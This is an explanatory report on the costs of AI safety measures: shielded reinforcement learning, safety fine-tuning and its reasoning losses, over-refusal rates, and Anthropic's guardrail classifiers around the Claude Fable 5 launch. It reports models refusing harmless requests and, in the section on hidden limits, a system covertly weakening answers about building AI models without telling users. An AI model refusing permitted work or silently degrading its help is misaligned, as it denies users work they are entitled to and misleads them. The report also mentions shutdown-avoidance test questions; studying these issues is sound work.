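With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. The agent trained without a shield had lost 100 points for every defeat in training, so it had already learned to avoid most collisions and the shield had little to correct.

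In the same paper, a much simpler agent benefited far more from training with the shield. It won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 when trained without the shield. The shield was apparently on during both tests. The agent's only input was its distance to the next apple, so it had little chance of learning to avoid the other snake by itself.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a modest gain from training with the filter in tests on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, scoring up to 250 points for staying close to the path. The safety limits were 5 percent narrower than the path, so some loss of points was unavoidable. One group of agents trained normally with PPO, in some cases with a penalty for each step that broke a limit. For the other group, the researchers filtered every action, subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction,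 and started each episode from a state that the filter had certified as safe.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Adding a filter to the ordinary agent lowered its score by 21.9 points. The best agent that trained with the filter scored 8.0 points below the unfiltered original, so training with the filter recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss. But training with a simple penalty for violations instead of the filter recovered almost half. The 3.8-point difference between the two methods is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 14 points. Results were similar in flights with a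 real drone, where the best agent trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for one trained with a penalty and 264 for the ordinary agent.

An agent can learn much of what it needs to know about the limits from penalties alone, but it has to break the limits to learn them. In the simulation, agents without the filter broke the limits in 67 to 83 percent of their training steps, compared with about 0.2 percent for agents with it. A developer training a real drone would care far more about that difference than about a few points of final score.

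With the filter, the drone reached a score of 200 in about 40 percent as many training steps, but each step took about five times as long, so reaching that score took about twice as much computing time. In the more detailed simulator that the researchers used before the real flights, the filter added only about 13 percent to the time per step, because the simulator was already slow.

Hamilton and colleagues give a reason to distrust larger gains in this literature. They reran published studies with the original code and found comparisons that favoured the safe methods, in some cases by giving only the safe agents easier starting positions or carefully tuned settings. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this. The drone study tested all its agents from the same starting positions, but it trained only the filtered group from certified safe ones, and that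 change alone improved learning considerably.

The newest tests, by Oh and colleagues in 2025, compared filtered agents only with agents that had no filter, so they don't show how much better an agent performs when the filter is added during training instead of afterward. They also don't show how to predict how much a filter will speed up learning.

### Dependence on the filter

An agent that trains with a filter may never learn to act safely without it, because an unsafe command doesn't lower the agent's reward if the filter corrects the command. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its results drop significantly without the filter.

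In one extreme case, the drone agent with a correction weight of 1 had the highest score with the filter, 214.1, but only 31.2 without it. In Snake, the agent that trained with a shield and no penalty won 172 fewer unshielded games than the agent that never had a shield.

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with a filter only sometimes depend on it. In their docking task, a spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that tightened as it approached. In a two-dimensional version, PPO agents that trained with one filter docked in 92 percent of tests with it and 34 percent without it. In three dimensions, the rates were 50 and 44 percent. Most agents that balanced the pendulum did about equally well either way, but the PPO agents with safe-action records depended heavily on the filter. Even agents with identical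 settings differed with the random seed.

A success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained with another filter docked in 85 percent of tests with it and 83 percent without it, but without it they broke the speed limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the limits in about half of their steps, so training with the filter had kept the spacecraft safe without teaching the agents to obey the limits.

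Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an agent's dependence on the filter doesn't matter if the filter always stays on. It matters if the filter can fail or needs more computing power than the finished machine can provide. It could also matter if engineers change the filter. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that become more permissive as a machine gathers data about its environment, for instance as a train measures how well its brakes work. An agent that finished training under the strictest version might never use the extra freedom.

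### Penalties for being overridden

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, which trains the agent to avoid interventions. Krasowski and colleagues found that this improved performance even with the filter on. The penalty's effect on dependence is less consistent. In the three-dimensional docking task, agents trained with the penalty docked in 89 percent of tests with the filter and 92 percent without it. In the two-dimensional task with the same type of filter, they docked in 73 percent of tests with the filter and 46 percent without it, so many agents still depended on it.

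The penalty worked very well with the filter that had hidden the speeding. When tested without the filter, agents trained this way docked 89 percent of the time and broke the limits in only about 1 of 703 steps. Agents trained without a filter but penalized for actual violations broke the limits just as rarely but docked in only 68 percent of tests. Across all the experiments, however, Hamilton and colleagues judged that penalties without a filter worked most consistently. They recommend combining the filter with a penalty when training itself has to be safe.

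The size of the penalty for corrections also matters. With a correction weight of 10, the drone scored 210.7 with or without the filter, so it no longer depended on the filter, but it scored 3.4 points lower than with a weight of 1. A weight of 100 lowered the score by another 8.3 points, presumably because the agent became too cautious. Without the filter, even the agents trained with high weights broke some safety limits, though they had learned to fly the path.

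In Snake, the penalty helped only partly. The agent trained with the strict shield won 776 unshielded games with the penalty and 698 without it. The agent trained without a shield won 870. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the penalty came too early. It punished moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, which may have made it harder for the agent to learn how its moves led to collisions.

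The 2021 method of Wagener and colleagues is a stronger deterrent, since each intervention ends the episode and costs the agent 1 point. They prove that the agent will then be nearly as safe without the filter as the backup policy that the filter used:

failure probability ≤ backup's estimated failure probability + (η + σ) ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

Here η is the extra risk the filter permits in a single action, σ accounts for errors in its risk estimates, and ε is again the shortfall from imperfect training. If γ is 0.99, permitting an extra risk of 0.0001 per action raises the limit by 1 percentage point.

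The last term is harder to keep small. If an agent can earn up to 100 points and falls half a point short of its best possible score, ε is 0.5, which adds 50 percentage points. A larger penalty reduces this term, because the more general form of the proof divides ε by the penalty. With a penalty of 10, the same shortfall adds only 5 percentage points, and the limit on lost performance rises by about 9 percent. But the drone results suggest that a large penalty can make the task harder to learn and so increase ε.

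The method also requires every state to have at least one action that the filter permits. In a state where the filter blocks every action, the agent receives the penalty whatever it does. It may still go there if, for example, it gains 5 points on the way and loses only 1 at the end.

Wagener and colleagues may have seen this problem in a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. One filter used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. The runner broke no limits during training but was consistently unsafe once it ran without the filter, probably because the rule sometimes left it with no permitted action. With a filter that planned several steps ahead, the runner stayed safe after training and earned a reward comparable to that of an agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization.

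## What does safety training cost a language model?

Safety training can make a language model worse at unrelated tasks and can also make it refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. How much worse the model gets at other tasks depends mostly on the training recipe. One simple recipe from 2025 nearly halved a model's scores in maths and science, while methods from 2026 reduced such losses to a few points or less. Over-refusal is harder to avoid, and some of the methods that protect reasoning increase it.

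### How safety fine-tuning weakens other abilities

Developers usually train a language model for safety by collecting harmful requests, pairing each one with a refusal, and adjusting the model's parameters to make those refusals more probable. Some of the same parameters also help the model do algebra or follow instructions, so a step that improves its refusals can make it worse at both. Saunders and colleagues saw the same kind of forgetting in their Pong agents.

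The source of the training text matters too. Human writers or other models usually write the refusals, and a model that learns to imitate their style may carry it over to other problems. Short safety examples can also do damage, because a reasoning model solves hard problems by writing out long working before it answers. If every safety example contains one line of thought followed by a refusal, the model may learn to stop thinking early on hard problems too.

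*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's word choices with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The two differed most in the first 10 tokens of a response, and the difference faded after about 30. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of an example equally, so it also wastes most of the training on imitating text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

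### The Safety Tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over a set of 1,000 safety examples. In one version of the set, called DirectRefusal, every example had the same short line of thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the examples came from the SafeChain collection and contained long reasoning by a larger DeepSeek model.

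The researchers tested reasoning with AIME24 (30 competition maths problems), GPQA (a science test) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). They measured harm by sending each model 1,000 harmful requests and having a classifier judge the answers. The full results are for the model s1.1-32B.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
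| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of training on direct refusals, using eight processors, left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. In the break-even formula, the one-off cost T was tiny, but the loss ℓ on every later request was very large.

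Reasoned refusals lowered the mean by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful requests. The two versions therefore reached very different levels of safety, so the smaller loss doesn't show that reasoned refusals would lower the mean less at the same level of safety.

The other two models took only the GPQA test. Training on direct refusals lowered each one's score by about 15 points. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles a model's own output. However, that model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The same training lowered LIMO's score by 8 points and did not make it safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

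### What one recipe can show

The experiment shows that a few minutes of crude safety training can badly damage a reasoning model. Huang and colleagues also write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, but their evidence can't establish this. They tested only models related to a single Qwen model, using one training method and one set of settings. Their safety training included no maths problems or ordinary conversation, although Ouyang and colleagues had shown in 2022 that mixing in some of the original training removes much of the alignment tax. DeepSeek describes a very different procedure for its R1 model, in which the safety stage uses reinforcement learning that also refines reasoning.

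The measurements are also rough. On AIME24, the 10-point drop after training on reasoned refusals amounts to three problems. The harm score counts some answers as harmful that many people would accept. One of the "harmful" requests asks what the f-word is in Spanish, so part of the fall in harmful answers may be over-refusal, which neither of the paper's two metrics, reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, measures separately.

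### Safety examples in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unfamiliar text causes the damage. The researchers had the model rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples in the usual way.

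Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Training on the rewritten examples lowered it only to 48.7 percent. The share of safe responses was 99.5 percent with the originals and 96.3 percent with the rewrites. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rewrites reduced the loss in reasoning score from 21.4 points to 8.3, and the share of safe responses was again about 3 points lower than with the originals.

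Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, a dataset that already contains careful reasoning about safety policies. Accuracy was 40.7 percent with the original text and 44.1 percent with the rewritten text. Some of the large gain on DirectRefusal may therefore come from replacing its single stock line of thought rather than from familiar wording, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

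When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original training examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. In a second series, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. Both series appear to include a run on 600 original examples, with results of 16.4 and 29.0 percent, so accuracy may vary by about 13 points between runs with the same setup.

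The best result came from freezing the model's parameters and training a small add-on instead. With rewritten examples, 98.7 percent of the model's responses were safe, and it scored 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its score before training. The comparison run with original examples had exactly the same safety scores as the untrained model on three tests. That training probably had no effect, so comparing the two runs gives little evidence about whether rewriting helps. But the successful run shows that a model can become much safer without losing reasoning accuracy.

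### Correcting the model's own answers

Rewritten examples are still fixed texts for the model to copy. Fu and colleagues instead train the model on answers that it produces as training goes on, a method they call OPSA:

1. The model answers a harmful or harmless request without any special instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads the same request with a hidden instruction, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and help if it is harmless. At each token of the answer, the copy computes how probable it finds every possible next token.
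3. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards the copy's.

Almost nothing changes where the model and the frozen copy already agree, so the correction mainly affects the opening tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies. The hidden instruction has to work well, so Fu and colleagues tried 30 and chose the one that most often turned the copy's unsafe answers into safe ones.

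They compared OPSA with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning on five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One used SafeChain's answers from a larger model, and the other, ThinkSafe, used answers that each model had written in advance. The averages over the five models are:

| Training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests (WildBenign test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 54.1% | 0.3% |
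| SafeChain | 63.8 | 41.3% | 1.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 64.8 | 17.2% | 17.7% |
| OPSA | 67.9 | 12.5% | 11.3% |

OPSA lowered the average reasoning score by only 0.4 points, but gains in coding offset some of the losses in that average. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 10 points on HumanEval, a programming test, with OPSA and almost as much with SafeChain, so the original model may simply have handled the test's format badly. All five models did worse on both maths tests with OPSA. The smallest model had the largest drop, 11.6 points on MATH500, which fits Askell and colleagues' earlier finding that small models lose the most.

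### Protecting abilities during training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* leaves the examples alone and changes the training steps. At regular intervals, the method uses a small sample of general tasks to find the directions in which changing the parameters would affect those tasks most. It then removes those directions from each safety step. For a step g and a direction u of length 1,

corrected step = g − (g · u)u

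If a model had two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the corrected step would be (0, 4). The model still learns from the safety example, but only through changes that, for very small steps, don't affect its performance on the sampled tasks.

Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 64.3 to 57.3. Fine-tuning with corrected training steps lowered it only to 63.0. The model's score on StrongReject, a safety test, rose from 44.8 to 90.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 87.4 with the correction. The correction increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

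The correction preserves only the abilities covered by the data the developers sample. When they sampled only helpful conversations in a related experiment, the model scored 1.94 percent on a test of factual recall, down from 3.33 before safety training. Sampling questions about truthfulness raised the score to 3.17. On AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately misleading wording, both versions of the fine-tuned model fell from 77.6 to about 70.

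*SAVeR²* combines a similar correction with reinforcement learning. A grader model rewards the trained model for checking whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two agree, and offering safe advice when it refuses. Training includes maths and programming tasks at the same time. If a safety training step would make the model worse at those tasks, the method removes the conflicting part of the step.

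For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The correction itself did little to limit these losses, since without it the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 90.6 on MATH500, 2.2 points below its score before safety training. Most of the protection against lost ability probably comes from training on the model's own answers and from the maths and programming practice.

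However, safety training that reduces a model's performance less can require more computation. The DeepSeek-R1 run used 1,024 processors for 500 steps, whereas Huang and colleagues needed eight processors for ten minutes.

### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also begin safety training during pretraining, by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the text. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models, using questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the share was 34 percent for the model trained without the added documents and 9 percent for the model trained with them.

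Adding the documents throughout pretraining lowered average capability by 4 points. Adding them only near the end halved the drop and kept most of the benefit with about a tenth of the documents. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The questions also test what an AI system would choose to do for itself, not whether it would refuse a user's harmful request, so developers would probably still need refusal training.

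### Does the tax belong to safety or to the recipe?

Most of the loss in reasoning comes from the training recipe. The clearest evidence is the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, which lost 39 points when trained on stock refusals and 9 when trained on rewritten ones, at nearly the same level of safety. Rewording the refusals recovered 30 points, so safety itself didn't require the larger loss. The studies use different models and tests, so we can't rank the methods from their results. Most of the models are also far smaller than commercial ones.

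The new methods may move the cost from reasoning to over-refusal, and the results partly support this. *SAVeR²* reports safety scores for its 7-billion-parameter model that match those of a version trained without harmless requests. That version refused 47.67 percent of harmless requests on three tests, compared with 4.67 percent before safety training. Adding harmless requests to the training cut refusals to 22.33 percent, but the safety score on two tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. OPSA kept reasoning almost intact, but refusals on WildBenign rose from at most 0.5 percent to between 8 and 21 percent, depending on the model.

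Even so, the training recipe accounts for some of the over-refusal, because a model trained only on refusals gets little information about when not to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3 to 89.3 percent but cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 100 to 51.8 percent. A model trained on ten harmful requests from R1-ACT, another safety dataset, answered 43.8 percent of the harmless requests. With the full set of 959 examples, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81.2 percent.

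Better training examples can't remove every refusal of a harmless request. A student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin in the same words. If the answer is dangerous enough, even the best safe policy has to refuse both, so the student's loss is unavoidable.

### How evaluators test for over-refusal

Evaluators send the model harmless requests and count how many it refuses, usually using another model to identify refusals. XSTest, a widely used set, contains safe requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. WildBenign takes harmless requests from a larger collection of attempts to trick models. OKTest and FalseReject also test whether models refuse harmless requests.

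The share of harmless requests that a model refuses varies considerably with the test. After training with harmless requests from FalseReject, the *SAVeR²* model still refused 39 percent of those in FalseReject, along with 18 percent in OKTest and 10 percent in XSTest. The OPSA models refused at most 5.2 percent in XSTest, but one of them refused 20.8 percent in WildBenign.

A low refusal rate can also mean that the safety training was weak, as with SafeChain in Fu and colleagues' tests. Refusal counts don't include the vague or weakened answers that Yoon and colleagues measured.

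### Over-refusal in current models

AI companies report much lower refusal rates in their own tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for Opus 4. The margins of error are 0.09 and 0.07 points, so these results don't show a real difference between the models. According to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.23 percent, and most refusals involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking.

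*Section 8*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives refusal rates by subject for 2026. Mythos Preview refused 0.04 percent of harmless requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview refused 0.01 percent of harmless requests related to disordered eating.

The summaries of Anthropic's later cards describe over-refusal in words instead of percentages. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and its card for Claude Opus 5 puts that model's rates "among the lowest" of any recent model. On cybersecurity tasks in a coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

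An outside test found a much higher refusal rate for Claude. On the public leaderboard *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33 percent of the requests labelled benign, compared with 4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. All three models now have successors. The gap between 33 percent and the fractions of a percent in Anthropic's tests probably comes mainly from the choice of requests, and neither figure measures how often ordinary users are refused. A better estimate would need a random sample of real requests.

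Fable's users encounter classifier blocks as well as trained refusals. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so the results don't include blocks by Fable 5.1's classifiers. Anthropic warned separately that these classifiers would still block some harmless work.

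## What do guardrail classifiers cost a language model's users?

Guardrail classifiers have little effect on most users, but they can deny people nearly all the benefits of a new model if their work resembles what the classifiers block. By January 2026, Anthropic's classifiers added about 1 percent to the cost of running a model and refused about 1 request in 2,000. In June 2026, the company put much broader classifiers on Claude Fable 5, and almost every biology question went to an older model.

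### Screening an answer as the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each topic, and the classifiers learn from these examples. Classifiers trained without the permitted topics block more harmless requests.

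The first classifier checks the request before the model answers, and the second checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check on the finished text.

Checking every token creates more opportunities for a false block. The average answer in a sample of Claude.ai traffic was 607 tokens long. If a classifier wrongly fired on one harmless token in a million, independently each time, it would still cut off about 1 harmless answer in 1,650. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reduced this risk by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

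Sharma and colleagues set their first prototype to let through as little as possible, and it refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. For the next version, they chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful requests while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false blocks on a set of long public conversations, with looser limits of 5 percent on two other sets.

The resulting system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons had a false block rate of about 1.74 percent, which suggests that false blocks become more common as the classifiers cover more topics.

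Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers also added 23.7 percent to the computing cost. They counted the tokens each classifier would read in 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and applied Anthropic's published prices for a model of that size. The average request was 19,323 tokens, presumably because it included earlier messages and attached documents. Both classifiers came from the same small model, so about 97 percent of the extra cost was for reading requests and 3 percent for checking answers.

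### A cheap check before a costly one

Most requests are so plainly harmless that a weak classifier can clear them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per request, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, then

average cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂

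In their first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what the second stage would use if it checked everything. The first stage can raise frequent false alarms because each one leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

The first stage still accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model already computes these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared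 with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it didn't make the final decision alone. In the finished system, it escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refused 0.05 percent of traffic, so about 99 percent of the escalated exchanges passed the second check.

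| System | Computing, compared with the older type | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (older type) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Some of the reduction in computing came from newer classifier models and better engineering. Updating the second-stage classifier cut the computing it needed by about two-thirds, before any reduction from the cascade. Anthropic estimates in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the computing for Claude Opus 4. The 2025 estimate gives a similar result, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent.

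### Why the published refusal rates disagree

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the older type of system, about a fifth of the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. They don't explain the gap, but they built a new version of the older type and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of conversations. That limit is much tighter than the one Sharma and colleagues used, which is probably the main reason for the lower rate.

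The unit of measurement may also explain part of the difference between the two figures. The 2025 figure is a share of conversations, while the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If one query in a ten-query conversation triggers a refusal, the refusal rate for that conversation is 100% when counted by conversation and 10% when counted by query. The 2025 figure is also imprecise because it depends on only about 19 conversations.

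The apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. Compared with the rebuilt version of the older system, the drop is 32 percent. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones, so its main advantage for users is that it needs less computation.

The summary calls 0.05 percent the refusal rate "on harmless queries". But Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refuses, including those it should refuse. This is a flag rate, and it combines two quantities:

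flag rate = (harmful share × share of those caught) + (harmless share × false block rate)

Suppose a system flags 0.05 percent of queries and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones. If 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, correct refusals make up 0.0095 percent of traffic, and the false block rate is about 0.04 percent. If 4 queries in 10,000 are harmful, correct refusals make up 0.038 percent, and the false block rate is about 0.012 percent. The flag rate therefore gives a maximum for the false block rate, but finding the actual rate requires someone to review a sample of the flagged queries.

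The 0.05 percent figure also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded its verdicts on a month of real traffic without acting on them. Users who are refused may rephrase the question, try again or give up, and a shadow deployment can't measure the time they lose.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience" than a refusal. It also argued that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as the restricted Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback, which made up more than 95 percent of the total.

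Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, because the new model, Mythos 5, could do useful laboratory science. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did so better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

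Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. It estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company expected some legitimate scientific and security work to go to Opus 4.8 at first but expected this to become rarer.

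The broad block was a reasonable choice if the alternative was no release, since even biologists were no worse off than before. But compared with a more precise classifier, it denied them nearly all of Fable 5's advantage in their field. The average is under 5 percent of sessions mostly because few sessions involve the blocked subjects.

Anthropic also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some work it considered harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin covers a large fraction of the work the company considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Blocking these vulnerability searches probably prevents little harm, because an attacker could use the other tools.

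### Limits that users couldn't see

The loudest complaints concerned hidden limits on requests about building advanced language models. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the system would make the model less effective on these requests without telling the user, rather than fall back to Opus. It could do this by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, for instance.

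Ready runs a small travel company and has trained some of its AI components himself. He objects that after a bad answer, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. He cites Anthropic's estimate that the limits affected 0.03 percent of developers, but argues that the share will grow as more ordinary companies train their own models.

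Hidden limits can harm a user more than an open refusal, because the user may spend hours working with bad advice. They also don't appear in a fallback rate, since the system never switches models. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the practice "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. Anthropic now intends requests that trigger these limits to fall back visibly to an Opus model.

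The safeguards also affected privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and find false blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers withheld their private questions because of this retention policy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation.

### How an average hides concentrated costs

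The independent testers found very different rates depending on the subject of their tests.

| Test | Share of tasks refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for software agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

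Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than everyday conversations do, so these rates don't estimate what an ordinary user would encounter. They are more informative about users whose work resembles the test. For a biologist, for example, the last row is a better guide than Anthropic's average.

Agents' Last Exam gives a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers performance. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0 percent overall. If Fable 5 would have passed the diverted tasks at its usual rate, the safeguards lowered the pass rate by 5.2 percentage points on those tasks but only 0.8 points overall.

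That assumption is plausible, because the diverted tasks were apparently no harder than the others for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 23.8 percent on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0 percent on the full set. However, the three scores for Fable 5 imply that about 15 percent of tasks were diverted, not 35 percent, so the testers may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

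A small average loss can still change a ranking. GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by 1.0 point on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and by 2.0 points on the full set. But Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index even with the fallback answers included.

A session rate can also understate how much of a user's work moves to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the classifiers again if it is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so an attached document can cause a fallback even if the question is harmless.

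An operator could accurately report any of three percentages for the same set of fallbacks. For example, suppose 100 people each have one session of 20 requests, and 4 of them trigger a fallback to Opus on their second request. The fallback rate is 4 percent of sessions, but the classifiers flagged only 4 of the 2,000 requests, or 0.2 percent. If those 4 people don't switch back, Opus answers 19 requests for each of them, or 3.8 percent of all requests.

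Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges them for requests that its biology, distillation or model-development classifiers block before the answer begins. The company does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says that false blocks are rarest in these categories. It doesn't charge for requests that other classifiers, such as those for cybersecurity, block at that stage.

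### From the August retuning to Fable 5.2

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June after the US government imposed export controls. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Software security users therefore faced tighter safeguards that summer, while biology users soon got looser ones.

For the biology update of August 7, Anthropic took advice from experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It then generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. After the update, doctors could get more help with clinical work.

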